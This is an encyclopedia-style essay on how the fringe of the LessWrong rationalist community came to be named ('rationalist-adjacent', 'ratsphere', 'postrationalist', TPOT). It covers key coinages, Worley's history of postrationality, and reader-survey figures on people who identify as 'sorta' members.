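# "Rat-adjacent", "ratsphere" and "postrat": names for people at the edge of the rationalist community

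## How the edge of the LessWrong community got a name, 2009 to 2019

The rationalist community is a network of people who came together around LessWrong, a website about reasoning well that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members call themselves rationalists, or "rats", and the name has little to do with the philosophical doctrine of rationalism. A wider circle of people read the same blogs, go to the same parties or work in the same organisations but do not quite want the name. Some of them call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "rat-adjacent". Others go by "postrationalist", which implies that they learned something from the rationalists and then moved on. "Ratsphere" covers the whole loose network of blogs, forums, accounts, organisations and friendships.

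Most of this vocabulary developed in blog posts, comment threads and social media in the 2010s, and hardly anyone at the time recorded where a word came from. Only a few dates in its early history are firm, and much of what happened between them is inferred.

### LessWrong and its diaspora

In November 2006 Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of human judgement that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His posts there became the initial material for LessWrong, which went live in a test version on 26 February 2009 and opened to users' posts in March, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Its central texts were the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on bias, probability and clear thinking. They were thematic collections meant to be read in a fixed order and later became a book, according to the LessWrong entry on the EA Forum,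 the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with evidence and reasoning. Yudkowsky also wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction between 2010 and 2015, which brought in more readers.

Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day, and was lowest in 2016 and 2017. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, many core members stopped posting around 2013, as the in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area and the demands of other projects grew. Yudkowsky returned to research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the Center for Applied Rationality developed its training mostly offline. Prominent writers left for their own blogs, where they did not have to consider whether a topic suited LessWrong.

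The most important of these writers was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and regular LessWrong contributor, who began the blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013. By 2017, LessWrong Wiki's *Rationalist movement* described him as arguably the community's most influential remaining figurehead, and his blog as its busiest single gathering point. Other people carried on at local meetups or on Twitter, Tumblr and Facebook. LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* lists all of these among the "diaspora communities". A rebuilt LessWrong opened to the public in September 2017. An account there had been almost the only marker of membership, but by then a person could spend years among rationalists without ever having had one.

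### People on the map who would not take the name

In September 2014, Alexander drew the scattered community as a fantasy map in the Slate Star Codex post *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map*. Blogs and sites were cities, sized by web traffic or follower counts where he had them and by guesswork otherwise. Tumblr and the local meetups each had a continent. Around the outer edge he put places outside the community that exchanged a lot of ideas with it. The mainland included a Catholic blog, a territory for "PostRationality" that puzzled several readers, and a giant wall between the social justice bloggers and the neoreactionaries, members of an anti-democratic political movement.

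One reader asked why neoreaction and a Catholic blog were in "Rational Land". The blogger Ozy Brennan, then commenting as Ozy Frantz, pointed out that the map also included two of the community's critics, and that agreement with the rationalist consensus was "clearly not a criterion for being a rationalist". Another commenter noticed that Alexander had included at least one blogger who would not have chosen to be there.

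The same thread has one of the few early attempts to count the people at the edge. Asked about the size of the community in Melbourne, an organiser who signed as Scott F estimated that it had about 50 rationalists, perhaps half of them very active, and another hundred or so "tangentially connected people" who would not call themselves rationalists but whose company the rationalists enjoyed. These are one organiser's impressions, and an anonymous commenter put the rationalists at only 30. On Scott F's figures, the edge in Melbourne was twice the size of the core, but he had no name for the people in it. A commenter called Multiheaded also declined the label "Rationalist", citing many disagreements with LessWrong's legacy, but subscribed to much of what Multiheaded called "SSC-sphere discourse", after the initials of Alexander's blog.

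### A tribe without a creed

Alexander gave a general account of the problem in April 2016, in Slate Star Codex's *The Ideology Is Not The Movement*. People kept asking him what rationalists believed, and he argued that several possible answers failed to distinguish them from other people. Many people are interested in being rational, and most of them have nothing to do with the community. Rationalists overlapped with transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits, but many people in each group did not belong to the other. Nearly everyone accepts Bayesianism, the practice of revising beliefs by the rules of probability, as a kind of statistics that is useful for some purposes.

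His own answer was that the rationalists are a tribe, in the way that Sunni and Shia Muslims are. In his model, a tribe begins with pre-existing differences, meaning people who already resemble one another in temperament and habits of thought. A rallying flag, usually a belief, an event or an activity, then brings these people together, and they develop a culture with its own heroes, jokes and grievances. The culture separates them from everyone else, and if it stops doing so, the tribe dissolves into the surrounding population. A quarrel over who should succeed Muhammad started the Sunni and Shia split, but Alexander thought that studying it would explain very little about what it is to be Shia today.

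In Alexander's account, the rationalists' flag was the Sequences. Whether someone liked Yudkowsky's blog depended heavily on temperament, so the people who commented there got on well and began to meet. Their meetings led to jargon, in-jokes, a favourite meal-replacement product, rules of good manners and some shared philosophical assumptions. Alexander treated beliefs as one part of this culture and denied that any of them was necessary or sufficient for membership. He had in mind people who told him they found it odd to be involved in the community without sharing some belief or other.

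This explains well enough why nobody could write down a creed, but it is less useful for understanding the edge of the community. Alexander wrote that the flag had produced a group with "nice clear boundaries", which is hard to reconcile with Melbourne. He called someone who takes up the flag without having the temperament a "poser", but he had no word for someone who fits in well at dinner and has no use for the flag. An anonymous commenter under the essay came close to describing that person, reporting that they tended to end up as "a half-member of many different tribes" through friendships with full members.

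Objecting to Alexander's account, the blogger thiagovscoelho (2026) argues that it conflates a culture with a community. On this view, a culture is a set of people who share traits and habits of thought and have gathered around a rallying flag. If culture and community are distinct, there are at least two ways to be partly in the group. Someone can share its habits of thought without knowing anyone in it, or know everyone in it but think differently.

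### Brennan's coinage

In a blog post of 7 May 2015, "Divisions within the LW-sphere", Brennan claimed to have coined "rationalist-adjacent" for people who agree with few or none of the rationalists' positions "but still like going to our parties and reading our blog posts". Much of the passage's later visibility came from the LessWrong Wiki, whose editors quoted it with part of the middle omitted.

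Brennan listed the typical rationalist positions as reductionism, materialism, moral non-realism (the view that there are no objective moral facts), utilitarianism, "anti-deathism" and transhumanism. Rationalists also tended to think highly of the Sequences and Slate Star Codex and to cite both in arguments. An adjacent person in the original sense therefore shared social ties and reading habits with the rationalists, but little of their philosophy.

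Brennan remarked that the term dated from before the idea of giving every subdivision of the rationalist community a name beginning with C. This suggests that the adjacent people were a subdivision of the community rather than its neighbours. It also means that the term is older than the post, though how much older is unknown.

The term is on record from May 2015, and Brennan's claim to have coined it is plausible but untested. Brennan was well placed to know, and no rival claimant or dated use from before 2015 has come to light. The Timelines Wiki chronology's entry for February 2013 does describe the medical research company MetaMed as the work of Michael Vassar "and other rationalist-adjacent people", but the sources under that entry have retrieval dates from 2017, so the phrase is almost certainly the compiler's. Still, anyone can attach "adjacent" to the name of a group, and other people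 could have done so without having heard of Brennan. In his 2016 essay, for example, Alexander called a writer "adjacent to the movement" while discussing a quite different movement. Any earlier use in private chats or at parties would have left no dated record.

The MetaMed entry calls Vassar adjacent, though he had been president of the institute that became MIRI and was about as close to the centre of the early community as a person could get. Within a few years of Brennan's definition, then, the word was used for something other than a friendly guest who shares few of the ideas.

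### Adjacent people and adjacent ideas

The wiki's editors used the term mainly for things other than people. Under the heading "Rationalist-adjacent" they wrote "Adjacent ideas include", inserted Brennan's sentence about people, and then gave a list with hardly any people in it. The list includes effective altruism, neoreaction, polyamory, a Facebook group and "wider rationalist fiction". LessWrong's *List of blogs from the diaspora and rationalist movement*, from May 2017, likewise has a "Rationalist Adjacent" category alongside categories for subjects such as AI risk and fiction.

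The two senses rest on different evidence. A person is adjacent through friendships and reading, and can usually confirm or deny it. Observers call a movement adjacent when they notice an overlap in members, topics or reputation, and the people involved may well object. The wiki's editors, for example, called neoreaction "notoriously adjacent" while noting that Yudkowsky and Alexander had both explicitly rejected it and that critics were the ones who kept making the connection. So a person who says "I'm rationalist-adjacent" is not claiming a tie to neoreaction, and neoreaction's presence on the list is not evidence of what adjacent people believe.

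People inside the community could see some of this confusion. In April 2017 a user called Alti complained on the wiki's discussion tab about the page's opening sentence, which defined the movement as "a set of modes of bayesian thinking", and asked what that had to do with actual communities of people. A record of the discussion survives at LessWrong.

### Rationalist Tumblr and the critic who counts as a member

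On Tumblr, even people who attacked every rationalist position were not entirely outside the community. A cluster of rationalist blogs had formed there by 2014, and Brennan joked under Alexander's map that it was a colony settled mostly from Twitter and from social justice blogging.

In April 2016 Brennan published notes on the manners of this cluster. Brennan imagined someone posting that they hate Yudkowsky, that the Singularity (a future runaway in machine intelligence) is a rapture for nerds, and that effective altruism is imperialism and full communism would be better. Rationalist Tumblr, Brennan wrote, would conclude "that you are a rationalist and trying to be friends" and act accordingly. A commenter called FeepingCreature later quoted the notes under Slate Star Codex's July 2019 post *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging*, and took the point to be that rationalist blogging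 is a set of topics, not opinions.

The example is an affectionate insider's comic exaggeration, not evidence of how Tumblr users sorted one another. But others noticed the same habit. Another contributor to the wiki's discussion tab mentioned the movement's "funny habit" of treating its critics as members. In the 2019 thread, one reader complained that rationalists had to accept AI risk, effective altruism and possibly cryonics. Another replied that some of the harshest coherent arguments against all three had come from inside the movement.

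The Tumblr notes are hard to reconcile with the post of May 2015. In that post, Brennan defined adjacent people by how few rationalist positions they held. Less than a year later, Brennan described a place where a person could hold none and still count as a full rationalist. Disagreement alone therefore cannot separate the two groups. The remaining difference is how people describe themselves and whether others accept that description, and "adjacent" is useful to someone whom the rationalists would otherwise claim as one of their own.

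### "Rationalsphere", "rat" and "ratsphere"

The words for the wider network came from "blogosphere". In *Maps of mindspace*, the researcher Anders Sandberg called the subject of Alexander's map "the rationalist blogosphere" and wondered in brackets whether "webosphere" or "infosphere" would be better. Commenters under the map wrote "LWsphere" and "SSC-sphere", and Brennan's 2015 title includes "LW-sphere". These early forms all refer to a particular website or to blogs in general.

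"Rationalsphere", a name not tied to any one site, was in use by 2017. It was an alternative title for the movement's page on the LessWrong Wiki, whose editors wrote in a footnote that August that neither it nor the clumsier "rationalistsphere" was clearly preferred. They also reported a narrower meaning, which they credited to a LessWrong contributor called Raemon. "Rationalsphere" would cover what individuals pursue, such as seeking the truth or improving the world, while "the Rationality Community" would cover organisations, meetups and friendships. That distinction does not seem to have lasted, since a commenter in the 2019 Slate Star Codex thread wrote of "the rationalsphere communities", plainly meaning groups of people.

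"Rat" is harder to date. The earliest dated example is /ratanon/, short for "Rationalists Anonymous", a message board for memes and gossip about the community that opened on the site 8chan around 12 April 2016. The name shows that someone had shortened "rationalist" by then, but not that rationalists were calling themselves rats. The Timelines Wiki chronology lists that question among the things still to find out. Some members dislike the nickname because of the rodent, but the magazine Asterisk introduced Brennan as "a card-carrying Rat" in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*.

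"Rat-adjacent" appears in the July 2019 thread. The thread followed a post that Alexander had written partly because people kept confusing his commenters with the rationalist community, though only 13 per cent of them identified as rationalists. Readers were discussing the guilt that comes from knowing exactly how many lives a donation could save, and the commenter xaneth suggested that one of them was relying on the "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics". This is a mocking name for the idea that people become to blame for a problem once they notice it or touch it. The commenter thought most people would not endorse that idea, "especially rat-adjacent people".

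Xaneth did not explain the term, so xaneth presumably expected the blog's readers to know it. The meaning also seems to have shifted. Brennan's adjacent people stood out for not sharing the rationalists' views, whereas xaneth assumed that rat-adjacent people were more likely than others to reason as rationalists do. One comment is weak evidence of a shift, but it fits the looser use in the MetaMed entry.

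The coiner of "ratsphere" is unknown, and there is no known early dated use. The word is probably short for "rationalsphere", just as "rat" is short for "rationalist", but someone could equally have added "-sphere" to "rat", on the pattern of "LWsphere".

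## Postrationalists and "This Part of Twitter", 2014 to 2026

The origin of "postrationalist" is better documented than that of "ratsphere", because some of the people who first used the word later wrote down what they remembered. The fullest account is *A Short History of Postrationality* (2025) by Gordon Seidoh Worley, a LessWrong writer who practises Zen. He first gave it as an online talk for Integral Altruism, or Int/a.

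The talk took place in mid-October 2025. The LessWrong notice for *Postrationality* (2025) still described it as a future event on 14 October. Worley published the text the following week, and in his newsletter, *Uncertain Updates October 2025* (2025), he called it "last week's post". He spoke from memory about events roughly ten years earlier, and the AI model Claude turned the transcript into an essay. He asked people who had been there to correct him, and one reader soon did.

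### The Berkeley reading circle

Worley placed the beginning in Berkeley around 2014 or 2015, at one of the parties that drew 50 or 100 people to a rationalist group house. He had a long conversation there with Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii, who had been reading the developmental psychologist Robert Kegan, and he and Ashkii were still talking at sunrise. The three then formed a group, officially a book club, that met every two or three weeks, with several others who came and went.

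They were frustrated with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Many of their friends had been through its training, which was supposed to help people apply the lessons of rationality, but in Worley's words the friends "still kind of sucked". He meant that they were not reaching their goals or improving their lives as he had hoped, not that they were bad people. The circle wanted to know what was missing. This was an impression of a group of friends, and Worley did not compare them with similar people who had skipped the training.

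He thought the first book was *The Inner Game of Tennis*, a 1970s sports manual that he considers secretly a book about Zen. Keith Johnstone's *Impro*, about improvised theatre, interested the circle for its material on masks and trance, in which a performer puts on a mask and becomes the character. Worley also counted driving and being absorbed in writing code as trance. Both books are about things people do badly when they monitor themselves too closely.

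They took their theory from Kegan. In his model, an adult at the fourth stage reasons from a coherent system of principles, while someone at the fifth can see the limits of any one system and move between several. The circle read two of his books and used the manual for his "subject-object interview", which assesses a person's stage, to practise on one another. In an earlier essay, *Outline of Metarationality*, Worley identified rationalists with the fourth stage and people like himself with the fifth. The scheme is flattering to those who use it, because they can always attribute a rationalist's disagreement to an earlier stage of development.

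The circle also read an early, rough version of *Meaningness*, an online book by David Chapman, a Buddhist writer and former AI researcher, and followed Ribbonfarm, a blog whose main writers were Venkatesh Rao and Sarah Perry. The Berkeley people met a larger crowd through Ribbonfarm who had similar interests but had never been part of the rationalist movement. Much of that crowd's conversation was moving to Twitter. The in-person circle eventually fell apart. Worley said its members got on with their lives because they felt they had figured it out.

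### Who coined the word

At one point in the talk Worley said he had coined "postrationality". At another he said only that he had introduced the word within the circle, by analogy with the way postmodernism grew out of modernism. He may well have introduced it there, but it is doubtful that he coined it, because Alexander's map on Slate Star Codex already had a "PostRationality" territory in September 2014.

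A commenter on the LessWrong version of the talk, *Postrationality*, raised the map as an objection, noting that it had featured Chapman and the Ribbonfarm scene. The commenter also quoted a 2014 post in which the blogger Darcey Riley answered readers who had seen the map and wanted to know what postrationality was. Riley believed that "Will Newsome or Steve Rayhawk invented the term", and accepted probable blame for the term coming to mean a cluster of blogs. Worley replied that he had forgotten Riley's post and that people should treat his talk as one data point for a fuller history.

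Riley's recollection implies that the word is older than the map, but no dated use from before 2014 is known, and Riley was unsure which of the two men to credit.

A LessWrong commenter has proposed a different origin, in which Chapman started postrationality out of anger at historical rationalism, the tradition of Descartes and top-down planners. In this account, Yudkowsky had started his own project out of a similar anger at what he called "old-school rationality". The commenter said that most of the self-described postrationalists they had talked to had picked up the term from Chapman, and that some confused LessWrong's rationalists with the historical ones.

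Chapman's own word, though, is "metarationality", which Worley considers basically the same thing as postrationality. Chapman therefore probably didn't coin "postrationality", but most people may well have learned the ideas from him. If the commenter's impression is accurate, some postrationalists were also rejecting a position that few people on LessWrong held.

### What rationalists were supposed to be missing

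When a listener asked for the defining feature of postrationality, Worley answered "integration". He thought rationalists underestimated how hard it is to live by what they had carefully reasoned out. In his view, they had seen hard thinking solve some neglected problems and overgeneralised. His example was his own depression, anxiety and low self-esteem, which he could not resolve by thinking. Thinking arguably made them worse, while going out and having experiences that showed him another way to live helped.

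Postrationalists also value knowledge that people can use but can't explain. Much of their vocabulary for this comes from *Seeing Like a State*, James C. Scott's book about planners who replaced working local arrangements with "legible" ones, which officials could survey and control. New York's numbered street grid is legible, while Boston's paved cow paths are hard to explain but make sense to the people who use them. The lesson for individuals is that it can be wise to act on a feeling they couldn't defend in an argument, provided they know when to trust it.

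*A Postrationalist Syllabus*, a reading list by an insider, the pseudonymous Twitter personality eigenrobot, takes a similar attitude to customs. It opens by declaring that postrationalism has never existed, then ranks Perry as its most important writer and Chapman second. Perry's essay "What Is Ritual?" uses anthropology to explore how apparently irrational behaviour might be useful. Although eigenrobot counts the economist Robin Hanson as neither rationalist nor postrationalist, the list includes him for how he treats practices that serve their official purpose badly. Hanson asks what purpose such a practice would serve well, whereas a rationalist would commonly try to fix it. According to eigenrobot, postrationalists wanted to keep the best of rationalism, drop the worst and "return home to the normies".

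*Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous critique, describes some postrationalists who object to the idea of universal laws of thought, some who have Buddhist or near-Buddhist objections to LessWrong's negativity and utilitarian style, and others who argue that it can be rational to believe false things. The critic quotes the writer Sonya Mann, who holds that accurate beliefs are useful only where a person acts on them and suffers for mistakes, and that people otherwise do better to believe whatever is advantageous. Mann's view is a more serious challenge to Yudkowsky than advice to go outside, because he had treated knowing the truth and succeeding in life as closely linked.

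### "Anything that works is rationality"

Rationalists usually reply that postrationality is only rationality under another label. Yudkowsky described rationality as systematic winning and illustrated this with Newcomb's problem. In this thought experiment, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects you to leave a second box, which holds a much smaller sum. Many philosophers would take both boxes, since their choice can't change what is already inside. Yudkowsky held that the rational choice is the one that gets the million, however odd it looks. By the same standard, using meditation or intuition is rational if it works.

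Worley had heard this many times, and he conceded that a person could believe in a rationality so broad. But he thinks that in practice the typical rationalist is "secretly a logical positivist", someone who believes that enough logic and mathematics could yield a complete and accurate account of the world. Philosophers had largely abandoned that programme by the 1960s. Worley said that plenty of rationalists disown it too but still act as if it were true.

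The charge is hard to test, and Worley admitted that he sometimes has to resort to "psychologizing people". Several LessWrong users have complained that they do not recognise the rationalists in such descriptions. One pointed out that Yudkowsky and CFAR give emotion and intuition a role, so they would count as postrationalists too. Another kept looking for concrete examples of what postrationality implies and found that ordinary rationalist reasoning could justify all of them.

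A commenter on the talk accepted that logical positivism had failed but doubted that this mattered much, comparing it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which has practically no effect on high-school mathematics. Worley agreed that the failure usually makes no difference, except when someone tries to prove that an AI is aligned with human flourishing. They would then have to formalise concepts that normally cause no trouble because the people using them share the same assumptions.

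But the circle's first complaint had been practical, and Worley had little evidence of results. When asked, he said he had not measured his own winning. He rated most of his days 15 years earlier at three or four out of ten and his present ones at nine. He credited much of the change to Buddhism, which he would not have taken up without postrationality, though many things can improve a life in 15 years. He had judged CFAR by how its graduates were doing, so the fair comparison would be with how the rest of the reading circle turned out.

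### From Ribbonfarm to Vibecamp

On Twitter, "postrat" came to refer to a group of people. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia of internet culture, dates early uses there to 2016. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* describes the group as only a loose association of cliques with no core canon. "This Part of Twitter", or TPOT, is a jokey name for much the same people, and according to Know Your Meme that community grew around the time of the coronavirus pandemic.

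Outsiders struggled to say what postrats believed. Yudkowsky, told that some summary had failed to capture the postrat thesis, tweeted in December 2020 that they were "way too post to have a shared thesis". *Why I'm Not A Postrat*, by an anonymous author, argues that they do have one and obscure it on purpose. On this reading, many postrats had concluded during the 2010s that public debate punishes anyone who speaks plainly and that culture warriors take over good ideas for propaganda, so they became ironic and hard to pin down. That may be true of some Twitter accounts, but the claim is difficult to refute because a lack of stated doctrine would count as evidence for it.

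Tara Isabella Burton interviewed some postrationalists for *Rational Magic*, a 2023 article in The New Atlantis. She described them as disillusioned former members of the rationalist community or neighbouring ones such as effective altruism. They felt that the focus on measurable goals, such as the number of malaria nets delivered, had crowded out the parts of a good life that are harder to measure. Many had become interested in religious ritual, Tarot, meditation or "shadow work" (psychological and spiritual self-examination). Burton also found a network of private group chats, Discord servers and Zoom rooms behind the public tweets.

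One of her subjects, whom she calls Vogel, grew up as a pastor's son, lost his faith and ran a rationalist reading group in Seattle before he turned to Nietzsche and esoteric religion. Another, Tyler Alterman, had been a director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He compared his time there to a "vitamin deficiency" that he had mistaken for a necessary sacrifice until depression and illness left him unable to work. He came to think that intuition was a powerful way to find things out, and that rationalists neglected it because it sounded like "woo".

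Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former CFAR employee who became a Catholic, doubted how deep the religious turn went. She told Burton that postrationalists approach religion much as they approach psychedelics, as something to try because religious people report more satisfying lives. If she is right, postrationalists kept the rationalist habit of asking what works.

The crowd also met in person. According to Know Your Meme, people who know one another from Twitter get together at gatherings often called "Vibecamps". In June 2023 a poster complained about how awkward some of the people at Vibecamp were.

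### Worley's regret and the argument over "vibestemics"

Worley said he regretted the word almost at once. In his view, postrationality makes no sense for someone who has never learned the rationalist tools it depends on. But an outsider can hardly tell a postrationalist who talks about integrating understanding into the body from someone who distrusts thinking. People who had skipped the rationalist stage could therefore call themselves postrationalists, and he believes many did.

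He used Chapman's model of how subcultures decline to explain what happened next. In the model, "geeks" create something, "mops" (members of the public) come to enjoy it, and "sociopaths" arrive to exploit the mops. By 2025, Worley thought the movement had splintered and become too big to be one thing.

The problem came up again on LessWrong in 2026, when he argued for a new word, "vibestemics", from "vibes" and "epistemics". He reasoned that people want an accurate picture of the world because it is useful to them, and what is useful depends on what they care about. Someone's "vibe" is the visible form of what they care about, so it influences what they come to know. He conceded that this short version was hand-wavy. He also wrote that rationalists will leave things out of their picture of the world to keep it consistent, while postrationalists would rather have a complete picture and accept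 some inconsistency.

One commenter with limited experience of TPOT and postrationalist-leaning meetups replied that the people there seemed to be a mixture of ordinary rationalists, people who gave little thought to how they knew things, and believers in astrology, karma or UFOs. The commenter guessed that the rationalist approach is best about 80 per cent of the time and common sense is best the rest of the time. The commenter added that postrationalists did not seem to switch to common sense on the right occasions, and that switching to astrology was mostly worse.

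Another participant objected that a typical good postrationalist was a rationalist who knows when to act on what feels right, rather than any of these. Worley largely shared the first commenter's low opinion of current postrationalists and called promoting the word a mistake. He wrote that, ideally, people would first train fully as rationalists and then learn where the methods fail, and "postrat" would mean someone who had done both.

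### Two Twitter bios

Two Twitter bios might read "Berkeley, climbing, bad puns, rat-adjacent" and "Berkeley, climbing, bad puns, postrat". The first implies that its owner is somewhere near the rationalists. She may be the friendly guest of Brennan's definition, or someone who agrees with most of what rationalists think but dislikes joining things. The bio doesn't imply that she ever belonged or that she has a quarrel with anyone, and she could become a full member next year without contradicting it.

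If the owner of the second bio uses "postrat" strictly, she is describing her past. *Outline of Metarationality* attributes the ideas to people who "first went deep on rationality" and then saw its limitations. Her friends could ask her what she studied and what she found lacking. She is also implying that she understands more than the people she left, which may be why rationalists find "postrat" more irritating than "rat-adjacent".

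Many people called postrats do not fit the strict sense of the word. Rao, one of the movement's central figures, came from outside the rationalist community. Burton's description includes former effective altruists, so a person could be a postrat without having been a rationalist. Know Your Meme treats "TPOT" and "postrat" as two names for one community, and says only that many of its participants used to be rationalists or effective altruists. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* blurs the line between "postrat" and "rat-adjacent" by describing postrats as cliques "adjacent to the defunct ruins of LessWrong Rationality".

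"Postrationalist" can also be a hedge, used by people who are still associated with the community but have drifted from its orthodoxy. This observation comes from the journalist Ellen Huet, who wrote about the rationalists for Bloomberg Businessweek in 2023, and encyclopaedia accounts of the community now repeat it. Someone who uses the word this way need not have read Kegan or have any theory about the limits of reason. Unlike "rat-adjacent", the word implies that she was once closer to the rationalists than she is now, but she doesn't claim to have gone beyond them.

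## What surveys show about partial membership, 2019 to 2026

No one has counted the people at the edge of the rationalist community. But some of the bloggers and volunteers who survey readers of its websites have asked them whether they belong to the community, and a few have included "sorta" as a possible answer.

In July 2019 Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex, citing "the survey", that only 13 per cent of his commenters identified as rationalists. He added that almost none of the rationalists he knew in person commented there, and warned against equating the comment section with the community. He compared the blog to a church picnic and more demanding rationalist projects to a monastery. A commenter called Watchman, using the same comparison, said 87 per cent of the picnickers were not part of the community.

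Alexander presumably meant his survey from that January, which 8,171 people took, according to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2019* (2019). It was a survey of the blog's readers, few of whom comment regularly. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) gives the commenting habits of 5,335 people, of whom only 99 commented once a week or more. Unless Alexander counted only commenters, his percentage describes the blog's readers in general.

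In 2017, readers who never commented averaged 4.5 on a ten-point political scale, where higher numbers are further right, while those who commented many times a week averaged 6.3. Alexander noticed a similar gap in *ACX Survey Results 2025*, from his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. The comment section seemed to him to be full of people demanding harsher punishments, yet 86 per cent of survey-takers wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

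### Half of the 87 per cent

Readers of Astral Codex Ten could answer yes, no or "sorta" when asked "Do you identify as a Less Wronger or 'rationalist'?" in what was almost certainly the 2025 survey. Of the 5,493 who answered, 700 (12.7 per cent) said yes, 2,396 (43.6 per cent) said "sorta" and 2,397 said no. More than half therefore identified as one or the other at least partly.

If readers had the same three choices in 2019, Alexander's 13 per cent were probably the ones who gave a plain yes, and Watchman's 87 per cent would have included a large group of partial members. The similarity between 13 and 12.7 per cent makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

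The surveys can't show whether the hedging group has grown, because the wording of the question has changed too often. In 2017 Alexander asked readers whether they were members of various communities. A Slate Star Codex questionnaire from around 2020 has "Less Wronger or 'aspiring rationalist'", and the later version drops "aspiring". Some people who would call themselves aspiring rationalists might hesitate to call themselves rationalists.

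Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2022*, with 7,341 respondents, and *ACX Survey Results 2024*, with 5,981, link to the raw answers but do not discuss this question, and no comparison across the years has been found. The blog's *Sitemap* (2026) lists no new reader survey in the first months of 2026.

### The LessWrong census

LessWrong has its own survey, which Alexander started and other people continued after he stopped, according to *The LessWrong Community Census*. The survey drew 3,083 responses in 2016 but 61 in 2020. According to LessWrong's *Surveys*, a user called Screwtape ran the 2023 edition and published the results in February 2024. That edition had 558 responses, and the next one had 279.

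In both years respondents answered "yes", "sorta" or "no" to whether they considered themselves members of each nearby community on a list. The list included forecasting and glowfic, a kind of collaborative online fiction, as well as the groups most relevant here.

| Community | Yes, 2023 | "Sorta", 2023 | "Sorta" among all who claimed a tie, 2023 | The same share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex / Astral Codex Ten | 34.1% | 33.9% | 184 of 369 (50%) | 100 of 187 (53%) |
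| Effective altruism | 28.2% | 34.7% | 188 of 341 (55%) | 81 of 150 (54%) |
| TPOT / Vibecamp | 5.6% | 7.3% | 39 of 69 (57%) | 34 of 44 (77%) |
| Glowfic | 5.4% | 10.7% | 57 of 86 (66%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| Forecasting | 15.6% | 33.3% | 179 of 263 (68%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Post-rationality | 3.9% | 12.4% | 66 of 87 (76%) | 23 of 31 (74%) |

The last two columns leave out everyone who answered "no". In 2023, for example, 21 people said "yes" to post-rationality and 66 said "sorta", so 76 per cent of the 87 people with some tie chose "sorta". This was the highest share for any community on the list. Readers of Alexander's blogs split almost evenly between "yes" and "sorta".

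Postrationalists may be unusually reluctant to label themselves, which would fit their reputation. In 2023, more people gave a plain yes to TPOT than to post-rationality, perhaps because it is easier to say that you spend time with a crowd than that you have gone beyond rationalism.

But the contrast disappeared a year later, when 77 per cent of those with a tie to TPOT also hedged. The groups are also very small. Even if the 87 people in 2023 had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 76 per cent would have been about nine percentage points either way, and the 2024 figure for post-rationality is based on 31 people.

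Another explanation is that people hedge more about groups further from their own. Among LessWrong respondents with a tie to effective altruism, a little over half said "sorta". Among Astral Codex Ten readers, who are less involved on average, the share was 74 per cent for effective altruism and 77 per cent for the rationalists. Postrationalists are a small group that most people on LessWrong know only slightly, so a high share of "sorta" answers about them is unsurprising. A survey at Vibecamp might well find the opposite, with many committed postrats and many "sorta" rationalists.

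### Why 2022 does not give a trend

*2022 Survey Results* gives a figure of 9.6 per cent for post-rationality, from a census with 186 responses. The figure appears to have fallen sharply in 2023, when 3.9 per cent said yes.

The 9.6 per cent figure for postrationalists represents ten people. The percentages for the various communities are consistent only with a total of about 104, which was apparently the number of respondents who picked at least one community. The ten postrationalists were 5.4 per cent of all 186 respondents.

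The results for 2022 also have no "sorta" category. Someone with a loose tie had to either claim the community or leave it out, and we can't know which they did. The equivalent figure for 2023 is between 3.9 per cent, counting only those who said yes, and 16.3 per cent, counting everyone with a tie. The 2022 count of ten people is therefore consistent with a rise, a fall or no change between the two years.

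### Half-members on LessWrong itself

The 2024 list included LessWrong. Of the 264 people who answered, 120 (45.5 per cent) considered themselves members of its community, 112 (42.4 per cent) said "sorta" and 32 (12.1 per cent) said no. Fewer than half called themselves members without qualification, even though all of them had filled in a questionnaire of about a hundred questions addressed to that community.

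The 2024 list also included AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many people had written in AI safety as an adjacent community the year before. Among respondents in 2024, 23.8 per cent said they were members of the alignment community and 28.8 per cent said "sorta".

thiagovscoelho distinguished sharing a culture from knowing the people, and that difference may explain some of the hedging. Although 232 respondents claimed at least a partial tie to LessWrong, only 94 had ever been to a LessWrong meetup, so more than half of those with a tie must have formed it some other way, most likely by reading. Reading doesn't show clearly who belongs either, since only 41 per cent of respondents had finished all or nearly all of the Sequences.

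The relative size of the edge varies widely by source. In 2014, the Melbourne organiser estimated that there were two people at the edge for every rationalist. In the 2024 census, roughly one person answered "sorta" for every one who answered yes. Among Astral Codex Ten readers, the ratio was more than three to one.

### A "fantastic active control group"

Screwtape's successor to that census opened in late 2025. The invitation, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), addresses readers who think "I'm not really a rationalist, more just rationalist adjacent" and says that they are of interest too and "make a fantastic active control group".

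In an experiment, an active control group does something other than the treatment under study, so that researchers can separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of taking part in any activity. The joke in calling adjacent people an active control group is that they have read some of the blogs and spent some time with rationalists, but haven't taken part fully. The comparison also has a serious use, because one aim of the census is to find out what makes people more rational.

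The 2024 census had already tried something similar. Half the respondents gave separate probabilities for two forecasts, one about Donald Trump's tariffs and one about cuts by his Department of Government Efficiency. The other half gave a single probability that both would come true. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, but the average for both together was 26 per cent, against 23 per cent for the cuts on their own. This common mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

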